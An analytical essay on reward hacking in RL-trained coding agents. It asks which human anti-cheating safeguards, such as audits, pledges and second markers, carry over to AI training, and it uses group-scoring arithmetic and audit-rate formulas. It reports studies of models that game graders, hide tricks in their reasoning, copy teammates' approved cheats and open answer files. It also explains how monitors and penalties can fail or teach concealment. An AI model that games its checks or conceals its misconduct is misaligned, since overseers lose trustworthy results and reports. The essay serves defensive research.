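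In the version of training that divides by the standard deviation, a penalty may fail to discourage easy tests, however large it is. Suppose seven of the eight attempts in a group earn the same reward. If the eighth loses reward because a check caught its easy tests, its advantage is about −2.65, whether it lost half a point or a thousand. If its easy tests escape the check and earn more than the rest, its advantage is about +2.65. One caught attempt therefore cancels out one that escaped, so the checks have to catch more than half of them to discourage the habit. When the other rewards in the group vary more, a lower share may be enough, but the effect of one penalty is still limited. An employer can make up for rare audits with harsher penalties, but a developer who uses this kind of training may have to check more often.

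A model that represents its grader can respond to a threat much as a person would. The late o3 checkpoint almost always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though no grader had penalised it for breaking a promise during the experiment. A credible statement that someone will run such a model's program against held-out tests might therefore lead it to write a better program.

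The weakness is that the agent may keep behaving well only where it expects grading. Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed the grader rewarded, but they did not compare graded work with work that the model believed nobody would grade. The weakness is therefore an inference from their results. It is a reasonable one because, under both beliefs about the grader, the late checkpoint set aside what it believed its developer wanted. A random audit keeps an employee careful because any case might be checked, but it would do less for an agent that can tell ordinary work from a test.

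The threat also has to affect something the model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might seek a high reward for the whole attempt, reinforcement of each separate action, or deployment by the company. A lower score would matter to a model that wants a high reward for the whole attempt, but it might not deter one that wants only to be deployed, unless the score affected the company's decision to deploy it.

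Developers often respond to bad behaviour by training against it. This may teach a reward-seeker that graders punish the behaviour in a particular setting, without stopping it from doing the same thing elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Penalising a model when a monitor detects misconduct can also teach it to hide the misconduct.

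To tell which kind of agent they have, a reviewer can give it the same task twice, once with a credible warning about held-out tests and once with good reason to think that nobody will look. If the agent writes worse tests the second time, its care depends on expecting a check. If the tests are equally bad both times, the warning doesn't affect whatever produces them, and the developer will have to change the reward. MONA does this by reducing Δr for easy tests to zero, so that training no longer favors them, whether or not the agent thinks about its grader.

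## Count how many attempts the agent gets

A student who fails an exam may get two resits. Each failure brings a penalty, such as a fee, a summer of revision or a cap on the final mark, so it makes little sense to use an attempt on a trick that will probably fail. A failed attempt in training does the agent no harm, although the developer pays for the computing time. Training compares attempts with one another, so failures are even useful because they lower the average that a success has to beat.

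The number of attempts also affects whether a trick turns up at all. If a shortcut appears with probability p in each attempt, then over n attempts

chance that it appears at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent tries a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the shortcut appears at least once in three attempts is 0.03%. In a training run of 76,800 attempts, that chance is more than 99.9%, and the shortcut will appear about eight times on average.

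The formula treats each attempt as an independent draw. A student who works out how the examiner marks can find a trick on the first try, and so can a model that reasons about its grader. Then p is high from the start, so limiting attempts gives little protection.

A large group of people can also make many attempts. If 10,000 students take the same exam three times each, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will try the one-in-10,000 shortcut. But that student has to tell the others before they can use it. In training, every attempt changes the same weights, so a shortcut that earns reward once becomes slightly more likely in all later attempts.

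### Why finding a shortcut is not the same as learning it

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and only the one that uses the shortcut passes. Under the group scoring described earlier, the shortcut then gets a score of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample version gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

When every attempt either passes or fails, the score depends only on how many do each. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the formula as

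score of a passing attempt = √(number that fail ÷ number that pass)

The score is therefore highest when nothing else in the group passes. If the seven honest attempts pass too, all eight score 0.

Most groups fall between these extremes. The table assumes that one attempt in eight uses a shortcut that always passes. It shows the shortcut's average score for different success rates among the other seven attempts.

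| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Average score of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0% | +2.65 |
| 10% | +2.09 |
| 50% | +0.93 |
| 90% | +0.23 |
| 100% | 0 |

The pressure to take the shortcut is about nine times stronger when honest attempts pass 10% of the time than when they pass 90%. For an agent that writes its own tests, easy tests will have the largest advantage on problems where its programs usually fail thorough tests.

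### Which junk answers took hold

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how a rare shortcut becomes common. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems and used a second language model to judge each answer against the correct one. Such judges can accept meaningless answers. One accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

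The researchers looked at 14 kinds of junk answer. Without added junk examples, the model wrote only 19 junk answers in 174,760, or about one in 9,200, so the researchers added junk to the 2,000 example answers they used to prepare the model for training. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that every kind got every share once. They did 36 main training runs with seven judges, including three control runs without added junk. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, for a total of 76,800 attempts per run.

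Before training, they calculated what they call the exposure of each kind of junk:

exposure = attempts per step × how often the model writes it × how often the judge accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of rewards that a junk answer earns in each step at the start of training. In one of the later runs, the model wrote "{" in 2.46% of its answers and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, for an exposure of about 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, on 86% of problems, but the model wrote it in only 0.66% of answers, so its exposure was only about 1.5. As predicted, "{" took hold first.

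Lyu and colleagues counted a kind of junk as having taken hold when the share of answers that were of that kind and that the judge wrongly accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure took hold first. Picking the kind that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six of those runs, and picking the kind that the model wrote most often in only two. The researchers then made six runs with just two kinds of added junk, chosen so that one of these simpler rules would be wrong. Picking the kind with the highest exposure was right in all six.

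How often the model could solve the problems honestly also mattered. Before training, it solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used, junk took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and never on the easy ones. A rewarded junk answer scored about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems, because fewer of the other answers in its group passed. This fits the arithmetic of group scoring, but the two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

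Blocking the first shortcut to spread did not help for long. In two repeat runs, the researchers rejected the kind of junk that had taken hold first in the original run, and another kind took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first. In some other runs, a second kind replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. A prediction made before training therefore covers only the first shortcut to spread, and a developer who fixes that one needs to calculate the exposures again.

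### When five attempts in 76,800 were too few

In a separate run, Lyu and colleagues added no junk and used a judge they knew was easy to fool. The model produced five junk answers in 76,800 attempts, and none of the 14 kinds took hold. In the main runs where junk took hold, it had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If the rate stayed the same and the judge accepted every junk answer, the model would need about 3.6 million attempts to reach 234 rewards. Rewards that infrequent might have no lasting effect anyway.

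Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) concludes, less reassuringly, that "there's no safe rarity threshold". Its researchers asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and in 47.7% by step 100. "Copper" started at 0.31% and appeared in half of the stories by step 45.

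The two results are compatible. "Tuesday" was rare, but it was still about 15 times as common as all the natural junk in the other study combined. Prime Intellect's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also 100 times as high. A rare shortcut takes longer to emerge, and whether it emerges before the run ends depends on how the developer trains the model.

The same experiments suggest that easy tasks are not necessarily safe. In a more structured writing task, the secret word took 77 training steps to reach half of the answers when the task was moderately hard, 38 when it was almost impossible, and about 50 when the model could already do it perfectly. The word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so once every answer earned full marks, the bonus was the only difference in reward left for the model to learn from.

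A pass-or-fail reward has no such bonus, but many real rewards do. The length penalty in the MONA experiment worked in much the same way. If eight programs all pass, and seven are equally long while one is slightly shorter, group scoring gives the shorter one +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed. Easy tests that allow a shorter program can therefore gain an advantage even where honest work succeeds.

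Some models also learn available shortcuts slowly or not at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to cheat when the researchers trained them directly.

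The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the peak cheating rates of two of them to 80–90%, though Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The stronger model had cheated without being asked, and the filter had kept those solutions because they passed the tests. A developer can unknowingly make a shortcut more common in this way before reinforcement learning starts.

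### When the agent remembers earlier attempts

An agent can also learn a shortcut without any change to its weights, if it remembers what it did. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, and hid the answer in a file the models could open. Each model played 20 sessions of ten games and remembered the earlier games within each session.

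GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first opening the file. Once a model had opened the file, it nearly always did so again in later games of the same session. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it in this set-up.

This is much more like a student finding an answer key than like training. The model needed hundreds of rewards to learn the junk answers, but here one discovery was usually enough, because the model could remember where the file was. Differences between sessions may explain part of the pattern, since the model may have been more inclined from the start to open the file in the sessions where it did so once. Roth and colleagues also accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and the basic instructions did not forbid it. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not stop it.

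Retries can have a similar effect within a single task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks with tests altered so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Letting agents submit several times and see why they had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Limiting retries may therefore matter less than giving the agent an acceptable way to give up.

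### What "unlimited" leaves out

Time and computing power limit how many attempts developers can give an agent. In *QwenGyre* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained models to build whole software projects from written descriptions. For the smaller of their two models, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average. A run of 48 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task, has 24,576 attempts, which would take more than five years if run one after another. The larger model's run took about 75 hours because hundreds of attempts ran at once. Some agents get fewer attempts. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a robotics agent that its developers trained on 2,304.

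The table shows how likely each budget is to include a shortcut that the agent tries once in 10,000 attempts.

| Setting | Attempts | Chance that the shortcut appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exam with two resits | 3 | 0.03% |
| Robotics agent | 2,304 | 21% |
| Building software projects | 24,576 | 91% |
| Maths problems with a judge | 76,800 | 99.95% |

Even the smallest training budget here allows far more attempts than a student gets, but calling the number "almost unlimited" overstates it. Longer tasks cost more per attempt, so a developer may be able to afford fewer attempts. They may also give the agent more places to find a shortcut, which would raise p.

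A developer can also stop training before a shortcut takes over and keep the model from that point. This works only if somebody measures the shortcut separately from the reward, because the reward keeps rising either way. The checks must also be frequent, because a shortcut can take over quickly.

### Estimate two rates before training

The first rate is how often the starting model writes easy tests, and the second is how often its honest attempts pass. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide a practical way to measure the first. In one of their coding environments, a program could earn full reward by passing either a trusted set of tests or tests the model had written. They marked the model's tests as harmful if the tests accepted a placeholder program that always returned 0, rejected a correct program or were weaker than the trusted set. A developer can apply the same checks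 to a few thousand attempts before training begins.

Suppose 40 of 4,000 sampled attempts have easy tests that let a wrong program pass. With 256 attempts per step, easy tests will start with an exposure of about 2.6 rewards per step. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no junk with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Easy tests are above that level, which would be a reason to fix the reward before training. The 1.92 figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one small model and 300 steps of maths training, and a longer run could give a rarer shortcut time to spread.

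If none of the 4,000 attempts has easy tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 58 attempts with easy tests in a run of 76,800. The sample therefore suggests that easy tests are unlikely to become dominant quickly, but it doesn't rule out that some will appear.

The honest pass rate should be measured with trusted tests, because the agent's own tests would count passing an easy test as an honest success. It should also be measured separately for each task. An average of 50% could mean that the agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never the rest. In the second case, an easy test would get the full +2.65 on every task that the agent cannot solve.

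These two rates are not enough to predict when a shortcut will take over. Across 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million attempts, Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where it cheated on half of its attempts. Giving the model more attempts per task or putting the easiest tasks first could make it reach that point sooner. The task order may have mattered because it left the hard tasks together at the end, when few honest attempts were passing. Repeating a run with the same settings also gave different results.

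Small trial runs can help predict when cheating will take over. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to simulate how cheating spreads, then predicted the step at which it typically takes over in a model with 4 billion parameters. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. When they used the simulation to choose the order of the tasks, cheating took over 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

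These estimates cover only shortcuts someone has thought to look for. A developer should therefore also read a sample of the attempts that earn high rewards on the hardest tasks, where the agent would gain the most from an unknown shortcut. The developer should also repeat the count whenever the starting model, the tasks or the number of attempts changes.

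## Test whether the agent has norms that hold when breaking them pays

A developer cannot list every shortcut an agent might take, just as an employer cannot list every way of doing a job badly. Economists call an agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every circumstance a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people can rarely write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas. People fail to foresee some circumstances, and find others too costly to write down or impossible to prove in court. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so the paper treats a badly specified reward as routine rather than accidental.

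In the paper's main example, a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A removal worker paid the same way would walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to the worker's contract, and a worker who ignored them might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Unlike the other two penalties, shame can work when nobody is watching. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, people develop the capacity for shame early. Very young children will criticise someone for breaking the rules of a game they have only just learned.

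According to the paper, an agent would need to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, rather than follow a fixed list of norms. What people condemn depends on the circumstances: nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred. In 2018, predicting what people would condemn was the obvious difficulty. Today's language models can usually recognize that ten copies of one test don't properly check a program, so the main doubt is whether this affects how they act.

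### Knowledge, habit and adherence

An agent knows a norm if it can tell which conduct would break it. It has a habit of following the norm if it does so in most ordinary work. It adheres to the norm if it keeps following it even when breaking it would benefit the agent.

Breaking a norm can benefit an agent in two ways. A task may offer a higher score for cheating while the agent's weights stay fixed, which is like tempting an employee once. Training may instead reward cheating thousands of times, changing the weights each time.

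| What the agent has | What would show it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It recognises cheating when asked | Whether it cheats |
| Habit | It seldom cheats on ordinary tasks | What it does when honest work fails |
| Adherence in the moment | It declines a cheat that would pay and that it expects nobody to notice | Whether training would wear this down |
| Adherence through training | It still declines after training has offered many chances to earn reward by cheating | Whether longer training would change it |

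### Models that know the rule and break it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on a task that asks for a faster training script. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
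|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The gap between 70% and 95% is only five runs, so these figures don't show that any wording helped or did harm.

Ignorance does not explain all of this. On another task, o3 planned to find the correct answer in the grader's memory and return it. When METR asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently judged its hacks acceptable.

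The high rates also come from a task where cheating was unusually common. Across a larger collection of METR's tasks, an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. It cheated over 43 times as often in the collection that included the script task, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program there. The wording of the instruction can matter too. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a similar task, and clearer instructions did not help. An instruction that described the situation in more detail reduced this to three in ten. The project also found signs that o3 knew it was being evaluated, so it may have treated the task partly as a game.

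METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. The difference between people and models is still large, and it fits the restraint that people showed in the die-roll experiments.

Those tests did not change o3's weights. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, examined what happens when training rewards the forbidden conduct. They trained four small open models for 500 steps on hard programming problems, using a test program that the models could fool. One trick was a command that reports success and ends the test run before it has checked anything. The reward was the same across five versions of the prompt, which all described the tricks but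 ranged from asking the models to use them to warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would.

The prohibitions delayed the cheating and modestly reduced it, but in every version almost all the programs that passed were cheats. A stricter test that didn't count toward the reward found hardly any real solutions.

The single-weight model of training suggests why a prohibition mostly just delays cheating. In that model, a norm can weaken the push towards cheating only by making cheating rarer. With an extra reward of 0.5 for cheating, an agent that starts out cheating 1% of the time takes about 220 steps to reach 50%, while one that starts at 0.1% takes about 2,000. In the version that divides by the standard deviation, the same tenfold reduction only about triples the number of steps.

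A person who cheats once may feel guilty and never do it again. To give guilt the role in training that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have in mind, a developer would have to reduce the reward whenever a judge predicts that people would condemn the agent's conduct. The judge would then be part of the grader, and the agent could learn to fool it too.

### Excusing one's own cheating

Hu and colleagues questioned a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training it with the sternest prohibition. Both times it correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks. But when asked about its own use of a trick, it sometimes answered that the trick would prevent reward hacking. Training made such answers more common, especially for the command that ends the test run.

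This model wrote out its reasoning before each program, and that reasoning changed in a similar way. With a neutral prompt, the model openly described the trick in 97.7% of its cheats. When the prompt forbade cheating, it never openly described the trick when it cheated. It left the trick out of its reasoning in 78.4% of those cheats and gave it an innocent purpose in the rest.

People also make excuses for themselves, but the model need not have felt anything like guilt. Training rewarded the format of the reasoning, not its content, so the model may have learned to combine text that fit the prohibition with code that earned the reward. Not every model did this. One Google model still described its tricks openly in almost nine out of ten cheats when the prompt forbade them. A reviewer who asks an agent about cheating in general is therefore testing its knowledge, and may get a different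 answer by asking about the agent's own work.

Self-review relies on the agent judging its own work fairly. Hu and colleagues tested self-review in a system where one model plans a program and another writes the code. The planner had learned to cheat and put tricks into its plans. After each attempt, a prompt asked the programmer whether its code really solved the problem or got around the tests, and let it revise. Every model tested as the programmer then cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

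A separate model acting as reviewer blocked most cheats. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the faulty tests. When the planner and programmer received the rejections as feedback, several reviewers let through no cheats or almost none. Those reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so a developer has to count both missed cheats and wrongful rejections.

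### Why models differ

Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating passes from one agent to another. They gave models up to ten example programs written by one of two models trained to cheat, then set them new problems. One cheater usually added a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. The other used the command that ends the test run. The table shows how often five models copied each trick when given ten examples. The last column covers only cases where the model's first program failed and it could try again after seeing the errors.

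| Model | Copied the settings file | Copied the command | Used a trick after failing, with settings-file examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |

The claim that no agent has norms cannot explain differences this large. But not all the copying shows a lack of norms. The settings file looks like ordinary testing equipment, so Claude Opus 4.7 may often have included it without realizing what the file did. It copied the command much less often, and the command is harder to mistake for part of a solution. A low cheating rate can also mislead, because a weak model may be unable to make a trick work. GPT-5.5 is capable enough, and it hardly ever cheated on its first try, but it cheated in about a quarter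 of cases after a failure. Its initial restraint therefore looks more like a habit than adherence to a norm.

Some of the variation probably comes from how developers train their models. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

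Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice worked at least as well and used a small fraction of the text. Learning to advise other people changed how the model itself behaved. Training on close copies of the test was less useful because the improvement did not extend to separate audits.

The gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless conduct and so pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when training encourages it. Their results are good evidence of a habit that extends to new situations, but they do not test whether the habit would survive training that rewards breaking it.

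Other attempts to instil norms have had mixed results. Several use midtraining, which trains a model on specially written documents before later stages of training.

- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models documents about the principles they were meant to follow. Two models could then go through identical later training and come out with different values, depending on the documents.
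- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in more realistic tests.
- Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

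### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that whether an agent cheats can depend heavily on what it sees its teammates do. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one wrong test that every correct program failed. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

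Vaid compares this with research on conformity, which finds that people follow what others in a group do, and break a rule more readily after seeing someone break it with approval. The agents also responded to approval. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance. Approval could lead agents to cheat even without an example to copy. When told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence.

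A warning from an honest teammate also helped, but mostly when the system had not yet approved the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had approved.

But the example may also have helped agents cheat by showing them how. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Crediting the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Similarly, a person who sees a colleague caught fiddling expenses learns how to do it as well as that the firm disapproves. Vaid tested no people, so we can't tell from these experiments whether agents conform more than people do. In the die-roll experiments, where everyone already knew how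 to lie, beliefs about other people's honesty had no clear effect.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a rare cheat to spread through a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing programs of the one before:

R = k × θ ÷ u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and u is the chance that it succeeds when none are cheats. A rare cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying the cheat, R is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the problems, and about 1.7 if they solve 30%. On easy problems, honest solutions crowd out the cheats. In some chains on hard problems, agents also added comments to their programs that justified the cheat more and more persuasively.

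Agents can lose a bad habit more easily than people can, because much of it depends on what they have just read. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation removed most of the effect, although cheating that enters later training data could last much longer.

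Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never used it, and reported the faulty test every time. This is the best evidence here of a model following a norm in the moment, since cheating was easy and the system appeared to approve of it. It does not show what the model would do if it were sure nobody would look. With only 84 cases, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5%, and at that rate training would have plenty of chances to reward a cheat.

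### Why permission can protect a norm

When training rewards one kind of cheating, other norms may weaken too. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (a form of reward hacking) also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable remedy in that study. This means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but its other conduct worsens much less or not at all.

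Poker helps explain why this might work. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that bluffing in poker is not dishonest, because the rules allow it, whereas stacking the deck is. If the prompt forbids cheating but training rewards it, each rewarded cheat also gives the model practice in ignoring instructions. If the prompt allows cheating, the same code follows the instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to weaken the model's tendency to follow them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Rogero notes that the method has known gaps.

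Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a model with 70 billion parameters. Models that had learned to cheat with permission scored about as well on tests of other misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tried. Even where inoculation prompting works, it would not improve the tests an agent writes for itself, but it might keep an agent that writes easy tests from also lying to its users.

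Jose and Stastny then tested whether teaching the model a belief beforehand could replace the permission. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weak points. The model adopted this view by every measure of belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheats.

But after reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The researchers suggest that the documents failed to override the model's existing link between cheating and being a bad AI, and may have strengthened it. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views the model didn't already associate with it did shape its later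 behaviour as intended.

The experiment used one model with four or five runs per condition, and larger sets of documents might work better. It is still a strong warning against testing norms by interview. A reviewer who had questioned the model would have concluded that it had adopted the belief, and would have wrongly predicted the effect of further training.

### How far the claim is true

"No internalised norms" is too strong a claim about all agents. Many know the relevant norms, many habitually follow them, and at least one kept to a rule while its teammates profited from breaking it. The claim is closer to the truth for an agent whose training rewards cheating. The four small models trained this way came to cheat whatever their instructions said, and nobody has shown that a larger model wouldn't. People also break norms when they are tempted or when those around them do, but no employer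 can train an employee that way.

An agent's role can also be too vague for any norm to apply clearly. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss someone who cheats at solitaire. The player might be breaking the rules, or might have decided to play a looser game. An agent told only to "write tests and make them pass" could assume the user wants easy tests. To assess its norms fairly, an evaluator first has to tell it the purpose, for example that the tests should catch faults in programs other people will use.

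### A test that would show adherence

The experiment needs tasks on which the agent's honest programs often fail, so that the agent would gain by writing easy tests. It also needs a measure that the agent cannot influence, such as the share of deliberately broken programs that the agent's tests catch, together with a check that those tests accept correct programs.

1. **Check what it knows.** Show the agent several sets of tests and ask which are adequate. Present some as another programmer's work and some as its own, since the answers may differ.
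2. **Make cheating pay.** Have it write tests under two conditions, one in which easy tests gain it nothing and one in which they raise its score and it has good reason to think that nobody will check. Give it an honest way to report that it is stuck. Then repeat the second condition with a teammate's accepted cheat in view.
3. **Train a copy.** Reward the copy for passing its own tests, and measure the quality of those tests throughout. Train a second copy that has had no special training in the norm, and record how often each writes easy tests at the start, because a lower starting rate alone will delay the habit.
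4. **Look for wider damage.** Check whether the trained copy has become less honest in other work, such as its reports to users.

An agent shows adherence in the moment if its tests are equally good in both conditions of the second step, and adherence through training if they stay good in the third. The third step should last at least as long as the training the developer plans and be repeated over several runs. Developers often leave this step out. For instance, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports improvements in model behavior but does not test whether they last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

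An agent that passes the second step but fails the third may still be safe to use as long as its weights stay fixed. The developer would have to repeat the test after any further training, because the agent's good conduct might not carry over to the new version.

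## Decide which safeguards to keep, change or replace

An agent that fails a test of its norms may still be safe to use if its safeguards don't rely on those norms. If a safeguard relies on a motive, such as fear of later loss or a norm of honesty, the developer has to show that this particular agent has that motive. Safeguards that rely on information the worker cannot alter carry over from humans to AI agents much better, because a faulty program fails a good held-out test whatever its author's motives.

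The table gives a verdict on each human safeguard for an agent whose self-written tests affect its reward.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Replace for the agent, keep for its developer | Training usually carries no loss from one task to the next, but a developer can lose customers |
| Sanctions | Change | The penalty has to lower the reward of the attempt that deserved it; a threat alone affects only an agent that anticipates its grader |
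| Honour pledge | Replace | Agents that know a rule often break it when cheating pays, and training can wear down a habit of keeping it |
| Random audit | Change | The evidence carries over, but fear in the unaudited cases may not, so audits during training have to be much more frequent |
| Second marker | Keep, with changes | The marker has to run the work and needs some true answers, because training can teach the agent to fool it |
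| Separation of duties | Keep and strengthen | A developer can lock the tests away from the agent, or train a separate test-writer with opposed rewards |
| Limited resits | Replace | Training needs many attempts, so the developer has to look for shortcuts beforehand |
| Published criteria | Keep, but do not rely on them | They prevent misunderstandings but do not stop an agent that gains from easy tests |

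A developer can replace a pledge as a safeguard without deleting it from the prompt. Keeping it takes almost no effort and may delay cheating, but it is no reason to check less. The recommendation to replace pledges would change for an agent that wrote equally good tests whether or not it expected a check, and kept doing so after training that rewarded easy tests.

### How often an audit has to happen

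Suppose a hack earns 1 if nobody catches it and −P if somebody does. Honest work earns 1 with probability s and otherwise earns nothing. Audits happen at rate q and catch a share d of the hacks they examine. Then

average reward for hacking = 1 − qd × (1 + P)

average reward for honest work = s

so hacking loses when

qd > (1 − s) ÷ (1 + P)

The table shows how often audits have to happen under three sets of assumptions.

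| Chance that honest work succeeds | P = 1, audits catch half | P = 0, audits catch half | P = 1, audits catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 22% |
| 20% | 80% | Impossible | 44% |

Hard tasks need the most audits, because an agent that would usually fail without cheating has little to lose by cheating. If the agent's success rate without cheating is 90% on half the tasks and 20% on the other half, a developer in the first column could audit just over 10% of the easy tasks and just over 80% of the hard ones. The average audit rate would be about 45%, whereas a single rate for all tasks would have to exceed 80%.

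The threat of an audit can deter an employee from cheating, but an agent that cheats out of habit changes only when audits catch its hacks. A firm that announces a 40% audit rate but audits only 5% may keep its staff honest until they notice, but only the 5% affects an agent's training. A secret audit can't deter employees, but it still corrects an agent as long as the result affects the reward. An agent that anticipates its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint did, may also respond to an announced audit rate, but only while it believes the announcement.

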